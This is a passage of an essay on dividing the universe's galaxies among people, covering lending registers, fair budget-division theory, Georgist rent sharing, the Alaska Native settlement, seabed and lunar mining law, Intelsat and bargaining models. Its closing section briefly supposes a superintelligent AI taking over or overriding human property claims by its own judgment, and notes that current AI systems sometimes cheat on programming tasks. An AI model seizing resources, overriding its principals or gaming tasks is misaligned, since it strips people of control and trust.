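If each person owns her 10 galaxies, no community can take them by expelling or outvoting her. But a large reserve or a network of temples needs the galaxies of many people. One solution is for each person to lend her galaxies while keeping title to them. She records in a public register which project may use them, and can withdraw them later.

In the example, settlement projects would control 500 galaxies, wilderness projects 250 and temples 250. A headcount rule gives the same totals, but with lending nobody has to decide which groups count as communities. If the devout belong to two faiths, they lend to two sets of temples. A devout person who also wants some wilderness can lend 7 galaxies to temples and 3 to a reserve. Projects can't gain by splitting or merging, since each controls only what people lend it.

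*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), an online essay, sketches a version limited to the Sun. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. That is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now, so few people could use their share themselves. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than their share would have to rent the difference, and an automatic system would match them with the cheapest shares on offer. A reader of the essay suggested skipping the rent and letting people invest their sunlight directly in a project, such as a colony at Alpha Centauri.

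The essay also points out that solar companies might hire only people who rent them sunlight cheaply. A church could expect its members to lend it everything they own. Leaders would find such demands harder to enforce if the register showed each project its total but not the names of its lenders.

### Dividing a common budget

People who lend separately can miss chances to help each other. Suppose some galaxies could be sanctuaries, which people dedicate to worship but leave untouched. Conservers approve of wilderness and sanctuaries, the devout approve of temples and sanctuaries, and builders approve only of settlements.

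| Galaxies used for | Lending separately | Coordinating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlements | 500 | 500 |
| Wilderness | 250 | 0 |
| Temples | 250 | 0 |
| Sanctuaries | 0 | 500 |

If the conservers and the devout coordinate, each group gets 500 galaxies used in a way it approves of, up from 250, and the builders lose nothing.

Economists study such choices as the division of a common budget. If *p(x)* is the fraction of the budget that goes to use *x*, and person *i* approves of the uses in the set *Aᵢ*, her utility is

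*uᵢ(p) = Σ p(x), summed over the uses x in Aᵢ*

She counts every galaxy that goes to a use she approves of, whoever owns it. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, compare several standards of fairness for these divisions. One of these, individual fair share, requires that each of *n* people gets a utility of at least 1/*n*, which in the example means 10 galaxies. This standard is weak because all 25 conservers can count the same 10 galaxies, so a division with 980 galaxies for settlements, 10 for wilderness and 10 for temples would pass.

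Unanimous fair share guarantees more to larger groups. If a group *S* of |*S*| people approve of exactly the same uses, each of them must get at least |*S*|/*n*. That guarantees the builders 500 galaxies and the other two groups 250 each, so lending separately meets the requirement.

The core also protects people who only partly agree. A division *p* is in the core if no group could take its proportional part of the budget and do better with it. Formally, there must be no group *S* and alternative division *q* for which

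*(|S|/n) × uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for everyone in S*

with at least one member strictly better off. Lending separately fails this test, because the conservers and the devout together own half the galaxies and could turn them all into sanctuaries. In this case the only division in the core is 500 galaxies for settlements and 500 for sanctuaries.

The Nash product rule always finds a division in the core. It chooses the one that makes the product of everybody's utilities as large as possible. When no two groups approve of the same use, the builders, conservers and devout receive fractions *b*, *c* and *d* of the budget, and the rule maximises

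*b⁵⁰ × c²⁵ × d²⁵, where b + c + d = 1*

The answer is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or 500, 250 and 250 galaxies. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that the split is proportional for any number of groups that have no approved uses in common, and that each group's part is divided as if the other groups didn't exist. So a register could give communities their proportional shares by asking people only which uses they approve of.

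### Can people gain by lying?

Once a rule uses people's answers to move their galaxies, they may do better by answering falsely. Suppose five people with 10 galaxies each tell the register which of four projects they like:

| Person | Likes |
| --- | --- |
| Fay | A |
| Gus | A and C |
| Hal | A and D |
| Ida | B and C |
| Jo | B and D |

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each person's galaxies go to the project with the most supporters among those she likes. A has three supporters and the others have two each, so Fay, Gus and Hal's 30 galaxies go to A. Ida's are split evenly between B and C, and Jo's between B and D, which gives B 10 and C and D 5 each. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and it meets unanimous fair share. But if C's 5 galaxies went to A and D's 5 went to B, Fay would have 35 galaxies used as she likes instead of 30, and nobody else would have fewer.

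The waste could be much worse in a large population. A bound in *Fair mixing* implies that, for 100 people, no other division could give everyone more than about 1.9 times as much as the conditional utilitarian rule does. For 8 billion people, the limit is about 670 times as much, although only a contrived pattern of likes would come close to it.

Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, prove that with at least six people and four projects, no rule can always be efficient, make honesty everyone's best policy and give everyone a positive share. Efficient means that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, and a positive share means that at least something goes to a project the person likes.

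In a later talk with the same title, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) give a short proof for rules that treat all people alike and all projects alike. To illustrate it with the five people above, suppose Jo really likes A and B.

1. If she says so, B and C are in matching positions. Ida likes both, and each has one other supporter, who also likes A. The rule must therefore give B and C equal amounts. Ida likes nothing else, so both amounts are positive. Jo doesn't like C, so she gets less than all 50 galaxies.
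2. If she claims to like B and D, the answers are those in the table. Now C and D are in matching positions and must get equal amounts. An efficient rule gives them nothing, because moving C's galaxies to A and D's to B would help Fay and hurt nobody.
3. All 50 galaxies therefore go to A and B, which are the projects Jo really likes. She has gained by lying.

The full theorem doesn't require treating people or projects equally, but its proof, which the researchers found by computer, works through 386 patterns of who likes what. The theorem does assume that the galaxies are interchangeable and that people either like a use or don't. If people like some uses more than others, only a dictatorship can be both efficient and proof against lying, according to a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland that Brandt cites in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*.

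It helps if people want several uses together. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences*, study donors who care about the worst-funded of the projects they support, after weighting each project. Someone who wants a colony with both farms and hospitals might have such preferences, since more farms are no use to her without more hospitals. According to *Balanced Donor Coordination* (2023), an early version of the paper, there is a rule for such donors under which neither individuals nor groups can gain by lying about their preferences.

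Lying may also matter less than the theorem suggests. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that under the Nash product rule nobody can more than double her utility by lying. Jo could raise the number of galaxies used as she likes from 43.5 to 50 by lying, a gain of 15 per cent. In their simulations somebody could nearly always gain by lying, but never by much. People with very capable AI advisers might find such lies easily, so a society that valued honesty highly could still prefer the conditional utilitarian rule despite some waste.

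Even that rule is only safe if people either like a use or don't, with no degrees in between. In Forethought's case of a million galaxy owners, everyone would admit to liking flourishing civilisations, and the rule would devote every galaxy to them. But a person who preferred simulations of herself could claim to like nothing else, keep her galaxy for them and still enjoy the civilisations in the others' galaxies.

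### States that pay for holding too much

States could also administer the galaxies and pay compensation if they held more than their people's share. This idea comes from the followers of Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer who thought that the value of land belonged to everyone. Tideman, in *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, would mostly keep today's borders. Appraisers would estimate the yearly rent that each country's land and resources would fetch if nobody had developed them. If *Rⱼ* is the rent of country *j*, *R* the world total, and *Pⱼ/P* the country's part of world population, it owes

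*Tⱼ = Rⱼ − (Pⱼ/P) × R*

A negative result means that the country receives money.

Suppose the three states in the example hold 333 galaxies each, and every galaxy would rent for 1 unit a year. The large state's people are entitled to the rent of 600 galaxies, so it receives 267 units. The middle state pays 33 units and the small state pays 233. The conservers who run the small state could raise this money by renting 233 galaxies to builders, and would still have 100 to leave untouched, or 10 for each resident.

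The payments between states don't help conservers in the large state, who would still lose every vote on how to use its galaxies. But Tideman would also share rent equally within each country. Every person would then receive 10 units a year, so a conserver could rent 10 galaxies and leave them alone. If rents rose everywhere, her payment would rise with them, so she could always afford 10 average galaxies. She could still lose a particular galaxy if its rent rose faster than the rest. Ships couldn't send messages or rent home from most of the universe, so states would have to settle their accounts for those regions before the ships left.

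If countries disagreed about whether to put a resource off limits to everyone, Tideman would still let a global majority decide, with each country's vote weighted by its population. Conservers are only a quarter of the population in the example, so they could not rely on such votes to protect more than their own shares.

Tideman also proposes that countries whose populations grew faster than average should pay the others if the extra people were a net cost to the world. He would let regions secede, perhaps with at least 30,000 people and a 60 per cent majority, as long as they let people leave and claimed no more than their share. His reason is that people must be free to use their equal rights "in collaboration with whom they choose". The 13 conservers in the large state live scattered among builders and have no region of their own. But galaxies don't have to be next to their owners' homes,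 so the same reasoning would let the 13 withdraw 130 galaxies without moving.

### The Alaska settlement of 1971

Alaska has combined group property with individual shares for more than fifty years. ANTHC's *Annotated ANCSA* (2019), a guide from a Native health organisation, explains that oil companies wanted a pipeline across the state, but nobody could build it until Congress settled who owned the land. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act ended Native claims to more than 360 million acres. In return, Alaska Natives received about 45 million acres and $962.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)* (2021).

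Congress gave the land to 12 new regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, not to tribes or individuals. Village corporations mostly own the surface, and regional corporations own the minerals underneath. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, got money but no land. Alaska Natives proposed the corporations. According to the Lake and Peninsula School District's *Modern Alaska*, the corporations were meant to make the money last by investing it and paying dividends from the profits.

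Anyone with at least one-quarter Native ancestry who was alive when the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA) passed could enrol, according to *About ANCSA Overview* by Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska. Nearly 80,000 people did, and each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation. The settlement came to roughly 550 acres and $12,000 per person. Shareholders could vote for directors and collect dividends, but they couldn't withdraw their 550 acres or move them to another corporation.

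A few villages preferred to hold land as a group. Venetie and Arctic Village gave up the cash and the regional shares for full title to about 1.8 million acres, including the minerals, and later transferred the land to a tribal government.

The original Act barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. After that, outsiders could have bought the corporations and their land. The Act also gave no shares to people born after 18 December 1971, so by 1991 almost nobody under 20 would have had any unless they had inherited them.

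Congress changed both rules in the Amendments of 1987, which became law in February 1988. Shares now cannot be sold until a corporation's shareholders vote to allow sales, and no regional corporation appears to have done so. Corporations may also issue new shares to shareholders' descendants, to elders, and to people who missed the original enrolment. *ANCSA*, from Chugach, another regional corporation, calls this last group "Leftouts".

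But existing shareholders decide whether to admit the younger generation, and each new share dilutes their own. If a corporation with 100 equal shareholders admits 50 more and pays out the same total, each original shareholder's dividend falls by a third. About half of the regional corporations have voted to admit people born after 1971. Cook Inlet Region, which had not admitted them, paid a special dividend in 2000 worth about $50,000 to someone with 100 shares. Some corporations that did admit descendants gave them shares that expire at death. Shares of galaxies could work the same way, with each newborn receiving a share for life, but if people lived for millions of years, every birth would dilute the shares of those already alive.

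Land was distributed very unevenly. Sealaska received 365,000 acres, less than 1 per cent of the total, although about a fifth of all shareholders belonged to it. The Act partly made up for such differences by requiring each regional corporation to share 70 per cent of its income from timber and minerals with all twelve, in proportion to enrolment. If region *i* earns *Rᵢ* and has *nᵢ* of the *n* people enrolled, it ends up with

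*xᵢ = 0.3Rᵢ + 0.7 × (nᵢ/n) × Σⱼ Rⱼ*

If a region with a tenth of the people earned $100 million and the others earned nothing, it would keep $37 million. The regional corporations must pass at least half of what they receive from the common pool to village corporations and to shareholders who belong to no village corporation. The regional corporations argued in court for about a decade over what counted as income, and settled in 1982. Under the sharing rule, NANA, the regional corporation that owns the land under the Red Dog zinc mine, has paid the other regional corporations more than $1 billion.

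The corporations did badly at first. The economist Steve Colt estimated in 2001 that the regional corporations had lost about four-fifths of their original cash in business operations by 1993. In the late 1980s Congress rescued some of them by letting them sell their tax losses to profitable companies. Several later became large businesses with the help of oil, mining and preferences in federal contracting. The federal government took even longer to hand over the land. After half a century, the corporations had received 96 per cent of it, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *ANCSA @50* (2021).

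The ban on sale kept the corporations under Native ownership, even in years when many shares would have been cheap. But it couldn't prevent bad investments, and a shareholder who foresaw them couldn't withdraw her share. Revocable lending would have let her withdraw it, but a few bad years might then have set off a rush of withdrawals.

### Projects that need a permanent commitment

Some projects are worth starting only if enough people join. A reserve that needs 200 galaxies could begin with conditional pledges. Each of the 25 conservers would promise 8 galaxies, binding only if the total reaches 200. This solves the problem of who goes first. But if people can withdraw as soon as the reserve exists, a few could demand favours for staying.

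Lenders could therefore commit their galaxies for a fixed term, such as 1,000 years, and decide at the end whether to renew. That would be enough for a temple or a research station, but not for a conserver who wants a galaxy to stay untouched forever, because any later owner could choose not to renew.

Her problem is worse than the builders', because withdrawing a galaxy can't undo what has already been built there. Suppose that in each generation a tenth of the galaxies left in the 250-galaxy reserve pass to owners who would rather build. After ten generations 87 remain, and after fifty about one. Builders' heirs may become conservers just as often, but they can't reassemble stars that builders have taken apart. A rule that lets everybody change their minds slowly favours whoever wants to do something irreversible. Requiring a long wait and repeated confirmation before any irreversible use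 would slow this down.

American property law offers a stronger remedy. A landowner can give a land trust a conservation easement, which lets the trust prevent building while the owner keeps the land. Most of these easements bind later owners permanently. A conserver could likewise keep title to her galaxies and give away only the right to settle them. Her heirs might object that someone long dead was controlling their property. English judges shared that worry, and for centuries the common law limited how long private owners could tie up property, usually to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years, but it let charitable trusts last indefinitely.

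Distance will make many loans permanent, regardless of the contract's terms. An owner on Earth can't recall a ship that has gone too far to return, so her last real chance to withdraw a distant galaxy is before the ship leaves.

Even in a nearby galaxy, withdrawal would be hard to justify once people lived there. If an owner lent a galaxy to settlers and her heir took it back a million years later, he would be evicting everyone born there. It would be fairer to end the right to withdraw when settlers arrive and give the inhabitants title to the places where they live. Owners would then need to know that lending a galaxy for settlement usually means giving it away.

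## Which arrangement would powerful states, firms and people accept?

A person's title to 10 galaxies is worth little if someone with better ships can take them. Governments have faced smaller versions of this problem on the seabed, on the Moon and in orbit, where a few countries had the technology and most could only vote on the rules.

### The seabed rules that Washington refused

In 1970 the United States voted for a United Nations resolution that called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Nobody was mining it commercially, and nobody knew whose companies would be the first to do so. By 1982 American firms were among the leaders, and President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention because of its mining rules.

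Those rules limited how much metal seabed miners could produce, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Miners would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the International Seabed Authority, and member states would have had to help pay for its first mine. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member Council. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would have reviewed the rules. If it hadn't reached agreement within another five years, three-quarters of the members could have changed the rules, even for members that had voted no.

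Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. Developing countries had a large majority at the negotiations but little of the money or equipment. When the Convention was about to take effect in 1994, nearly every state that had ratified it was a developing country, so the Authority would have been managing an industry whose main firms and investors came from countries that had not joined.

In July 1994 the two sides agreed on new terms. They dropped the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to pay for the Enterprise and the three-quarters procedure. They guaranteed a Council seat to the country with the world's largest economy, the United States. They also divided the Council into groups. One group consists of four large consumers of the metals, and any three of them can block a decision. The five biggest contributors to the budget got seats on the Finance Committee,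 which can recommend how to share royalties only by consensus. In effect, the United States could have vetoed any formula for dividing the money.

One older rule survived. A company that wants a mining area has to propose one big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company divides the area without knowing which half it will keep, so it has a reason to make both equally good.

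Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by the end of 1997. Other states had met most of Reagan's objections in the new agreement, and President Bill Clinton's government signed it, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A Senate committee approved the Convention in 2004 and again in 2007, with the backing of President George W. Bush and the navy, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, just enough to keep the United States out. Opponents disliked paying royalties through an international body and didn't think the country needed the Convention to protect its shipping.

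### Mining without the treaty

American companies can instead apply to their own government under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the US government regards mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. In 1980 Congress also put a small tax on seabed minerals and planned to share the proceeds under a future treaty, but no commercial mining had taken place when the tax expired ten years later.

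In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote seabed mining, and The Metals Company applied for American permits within days. This Canadian firm owns the company that Nauru sponsors at the Authority, so it could choose between working through Nauru, a very small state inside the Convention, and the United States, a very powerful one outside it. Its first application covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. A new application in 2026 covered 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lithuania, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Other companies have followed, and Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of the process in June 2026.

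The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles these applications, certified one of The Metals Company's exploration plans in May 2026. Certification only starts an environmental review. Conservation groups sued in September because NOAA had not released the relevant documents to the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

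It is unclear how soon mining could start. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December 2026. But van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter that favours the industry, reports that a NOAA official promised the first certification of a mining application within two months and the first permit within 12. The December decision may therefore be only another certification.

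The government can also lease the seabed in its own waters without asking anyone. In November 2026 it leased 31.5 million acres for $6 million (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), or about 19 cents an acre. Only one company bid for the area, which lies off American Samoa, and it will owe royalties of 2 per cent for the first five years of production and 5 per cent after that (van Dyke, 2026, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*).

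A mining company that operates outside the Convention still has to sell its metal, and banks and buyers may hesitate if most governments say that the metal belongs to mankind. Someone who settled a distant galaxy and used everything on the spot would need no buyers, so other holders could not put pressure on them in this way, which is the main way to put pressure on a seabed miner without using force.

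### What countries sign on the Moon

Under a 2015 American law, companies can own what they mine in space, but the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) credits the law with helping private investment in space companies exceed $300 billion worldwide between 2015 and 2023, although rockets also became much cheaper in those years. In 2020 Trump signed an order rejecting the Moon Agreement and denying that space is a global commons.

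Later that year the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. According to NASA, signatories promise to explore peacefully, help people in distress, give access to scientific data, avoid interfering with one another and preserve historic sites. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not in itself a national claim to territory. The Accords are not legally binding, and signatories don't have to share revenue.

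Vietnam became the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026 (VietnamPlus, *US welcomes Vietnam's accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration*, 2026). The Moon Agreement has about 17 parties. Some countries, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, belong to both, so states don't always have to choose between sharing and mining.

States give up very little by signing the Accords, which explains part of the difference. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) lists San Marino and Albania among that September's new members. Neither is close to mining the Moon, but both gain a connection to the leading space programme. China and Russia, which plan a lunar base of their own, have not signed. The number of signatories shows that many weaker states will accept a strong state's right to take resources in return for being included,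 but not that they would give up a claim to billions of galaxies as easily.

### Intelsat

The United States has also shared a technology in which it was far ahead. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system and received service, technical information and a financial return. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States therefore began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

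It needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and a few other matters, it needed only another 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever, though most decisions overall were unanimous.

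The United States shared the satellite system voluntarily. The American company that managed it had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing an American system would have been a poor way to do this. The system also needed ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or let Americans build. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

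They also got a promise to renegotiate. Under the Intelsat agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States could not hold more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much Americans used the system. It accepted this loss, which is some evidence that a leading state can keep a promise that reduces its power. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and Intelsat had many competitors, so rich countries lost interest in the arrangement. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

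Phenomenal World is more critical of Intelsat, describing it as an early step in the American takeover of the orbits. By July 2026 the American firm SpaceX operated about 65 per cent of active satellites in low orbit. Both accounts suggest that the sharing lasted only while it served the strongest member.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project and eight other founding countries 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that agreed not to train rival systems, half split equally among them and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Forethought says the details are almost certainly wrong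 but useful to argue about.

A treaty that divided 20 billion galaxies in these proportions would give the United States about 30 for each American. India's part of the 10 per cent would be one galaxy for every eight Indians, while Tuvalu's would be about 500 for every Tuvaluan because of the equal amounts per country. The United States might well sign such a treaty, but few people would call it fair.

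### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI and that people, funds and governments everywhere should be free to buy their shares. A single country might own up to 20 per cent of a company. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, which would let founders or friendly governments keep control while outsiders received part of the profits.

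The main purpose of wide ownership is to give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company's property. If American billionaires, Chinese state funds and European pension funds all own part of the company, a government that seizes its property makes enemies of them all. Bostrom would also spread the company's data centres over several countries, so that if the American government broke its promises, other governments could seize the ones on their territory.

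Bostrom admits that poor people would get very little under his proposal. He compares it with a project owned by the US government alone, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, since Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's people. Equal personal shares of the galaxies would score 0 at the start, so his proposal looks fair only when compared with more unequal alternatives. He doubts that the powerful would accept something like a United Nations project, and in a preface to a later version he adds that he has no strong conviction that his own model is right.

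Intelsat and Open Global Investment both give the powerful more than they would get if shares were divided equally per person. A treaty on galaxies could do the same openly by auctioning a fixed part of the universe and dividing the rest equally. The rich would then have less reason to overturn the equal part, but everyone would also see that power brings a larger share.

### What each holder offers

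Equal personal shares would suit populous countries. Indians would own about 18 per cent of the galaxies and Americans about 4 per cent, although the United States produces about 26 per cent of the world's income. A government would also have to let its citizens own galaxies that it didn't control. Governments that can tax those holdings would find this easier to accept than rulers who fear rich subjects.

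Giving every state an equal share would suit small states but give large ones almost no reason to agree. Large states might accept shares in proportion to population. Autocrats would probably prefer these to personal shares, because their governments would own the galaxies.

Communities based on shared values would have few supporters in the negotiations, since states make treaties. Governments that restrict churches wouldn't want a worldwide church to own a billion galaxies. But religious voters could press democratic governments to accept this arrangement, and a rich person might like to found a community and write its rules. Groups without an army have sometimes won property because they could block something others wanted, as Alaska Natives did when their land claims held up the oil pipeline.

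Firms wouldn't hold shares under any of the three arrangements. They would want to buy or rent galaxies, or be paid to launch the ships. Even if nobody could sell a share, a launch company could charge owners a fee, perhaps one galaxy's worth of energy for every ten it reached. Under equal personal shares, a billionaire would receive the same 2.5 galaxies as everyone else, so he would have the strongest reason to oppose that arrangement if it banned all sales.

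### The smallest share an actor would accept

How much the powerful would insist on depends on what they expect without a deal. Suppose an actor has a probability *p* of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing. If it values a fraction *s* of the universe at *sᵃ*, it accepts a guaranteed share when

*sᵃ ≥ p, or s ≥ p^(1/a)*

If value rises in proportion to resources, *a* is 1, and an actor with a 50 per cent chance of winning accepts no less than half. If value rises with the square root of resources, *a* is ½. A quarter of the universe is then worth half as much as the whole, so the actor would accept as little as a quarter. Two such actors could take a quarter each and leave half of the universe, about 10 billion galaxies, for everyone else. If their wants were easier to satisfy, with *a* at ¼, each would accept about 6 per cent, and they could leave seven-eighths for everyone else.

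The two could also split everything between themselves and leave nothing for the others. If value rises with the square root of resources, an actor that accepts a quarter instead of a half loses 29 per cent of the value it would have had. On this calculation, neither has a reason to accept that loss unless the others can obstruct them or the two care about the others. But if each took 45 per cent, each would lose only about 5 per cent of the value, and together they would leave 2 billion galaxies, one for every four people.

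With square-root values, the American government would accept 4.2 per cent, the share Americans would get under equal personal shares, only if it thought its chance of taking everything was below about 20 per cent. With proportional values, it would have to put the chance below 4.2 per cent. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it could accept equal shares with a chance as high as 41 per cent. (This assumes that a government values its citizens' galaxies as much as its own.)

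In the example with 100 people, suppose the large, middle and small states have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of taking all 1,000 galaxies. Each government wants as many galaxies as possible used for its majority's aim, wherever they are and whoever owns them. The table gives the smallest number each would accept, and the number it would get:

| State and its majority | Minimum, proportional value | Minimum, square-root value | Equal personal shares | Equal state shares | State shares by population |
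| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, builders | 600 | 360 | 500 | 333 | 600 |
| Middle, devout | 300 | 90 | 250 | 333 | 300 |
| Small, conservers | 100 | 10 | 250 | 333 | 100 |

The large state rejects equal state shares whichever way it values galaxies. All three governments accept personal shares if value rises with the square root of the number of galaxies, but the large and middle states reject them if value is proportional to the number. A headcount rule for value communities produces the same totals as personal shares, so the same governments would accept or reject it. All three governments accept state shares by population in both cases, though only just if value is proportional, but this is also the arrangement that takes galaxies from 31 outvoted citizens.

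That result depends on the states' chances of winning matching their populations, as they do in this example. If the small state had the best ships and a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would reject population shares too.

### Before anyone knows the winner

The room for generosity shrinks as one side pulls ahead. With two square-root actors whose chances are *p* and 1 − *p*, the part they could leave for others is

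*1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)*

| Leader's chance | Leader accepts | Rival accepts | Left for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

An actor that is certain to win has no selfish reason to accept less than everything. The history of space and the seabed fits this pattern. The Americans and the Soviets agreed not to claim the Moon in 1967, two years before anyone landed there, when each still had reason to fear that the other might get there first. The United States endorsed the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind in 1970, but objected to the detailed mining rules once its companies were close to mining. These are only two cases, and Reagan also disliked international economic planning for reasons that had little to do with who was ahead.

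Even when the winner is unknown, the two sides may fail to agree because both expect to win. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each will demand 49 per cent of the resources, leaving 2 per cent for everyone else. If each puts its chance above about 71 per cent, their combined demands exceed the total. Independent estimates of who is ahead could therefore help secure a treaty as much as a clever formula for dividing the resources.

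### Threats, broken promises and unlimited wants

In the calculation, an actor gets a larger share by raising its own chance of winning or lowering its rival's. Suppose the rival values any share of the universe by the square root of its size. If a state can cut that rival's chance from 50 to 30 per cent by building more warships, the least the rival will accept falls from 25 to 9 per cent of the universe. The rival has the same reason to build warships. Both may spend heavily and end up with equal chances, or they may start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

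Weaker countries can make threats as well. In Forethought's AGI proposal, countries that make essential chipmaking equipment could threaten to withhold it from the United States or supply it to China instead. Forethought also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the possible threats, and suggests that the threats wouldn't have to be very credible, because the project would require so little of the United States. Threatening to withhold one's own goods is ordinary bargaining, but a treaty that rewarded people for not destroying things would encourage others to acquire the means to destroy them. Negotiators could set the shares by population and refuse to reopen them for anyone who made such a threat, if they were willing to bear the consequences.

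Actors will also demand a larger share if they doubt that the deal will hold. Suppose two actors with square-root utility each have an even chance of winning everything without a deal. If each thinks the deal has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and expects to get nothing if it breaks down, each needs 39 per cent of the universe to accept, compared with 25 per cent if the deal were certain to hold. That leaves 22 per cent for everyone else. If the chance that the deal holds falls below about 71 per cent, no division satisfies both.

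It is easiest to set up ways of enforcing promises while the parties still need one another. In Forethought's proposal, every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could use the finished AI system unless two-thirds of the founders helped unlock it. Nightwatchmen on the ships could similarly enforce promises in distant galaxies. The parties would have to inspect them before launch, when the leader could still lose something by cheating.

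Unlimited wants are harder to deal with. If two actors want as many galaxies as possible for rival purposes, and value each additional galaxy equally, the smallest shares they would accept instead of fighting add up to everything except what the fighting would waste. For example, if a war would destroy a tenth of the universe's usable resources, two equal rivals would each accept 45 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for others. An actor that values the whole universe more than twice as much as half of it would rather take an even chance of winning everything than accept half. Negotiators couldn't simply ask actors what they want, because moderate actors get more by pretending to be insatiable.

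### Will property rights last?

Some people think that agreeing on shares is pointless because nobody's title will survive superintelligent AI. If such a system doesn't share human aims, it has little reason to hand over the universe to less capable beings who might later replace it. If it cares about doing good, it may divide resources by its own judgment and ignore existing property claims. If it obeys a small group of people, they can take everything and reward only those whose help they need. New elites have often displaced old ones after great economic changes, and it would be easy to displace people who owned galaxies but had no army to defend them.

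Powerful AI may arrive within existing institutions. AI companies publish rules requiring their systems to serve users and obey the law. A chief executive who secretly wanted to replace those rules with personal loyalty would need the help of many employees, some of whom might resign or warn the government. Politicians, shareholders and company directors mostly own property, so they would have reasons to ask their AI systems how to preserve it. A fast transition would also leave little time to organise a revolution.

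This reply depends on AI systems following their rules, and today's systems sometimes cheat on programming tasks that their rules require them to do honestly. It also works better against a lone conspirator than against a whole company, or a company and a government, acting together. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, fortunes survive and grow, but even the richest people rank below the few who control the AI.

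The Soviet government cancelled the tsar's debts in 1918, and most foreign bondholders never recovered more than a small fraction of what they were owed. But after Estonia regained its independence in 1991, it began giving former owners or their heirs back the land and houses that the Soviets had taken half a century earlier. A new government can restore old titles if it wants to, which supports Bostrom's idea of giving many powerful people a stake in the same system of property.

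Even a small chance that shares will last may be enough to justify dividing the universe's resources. If the chance is 10 per cent, an equal personal share has an expected value of a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. The same doubt makes it easy for the powerful to be generous, because a government that promises away 2 billion galaxies today gives up nothing it can use for centuries. Since such a promise is easy to get and to break, the people who rely on it should ask for something harder to take back, such as shared control of the first ships.
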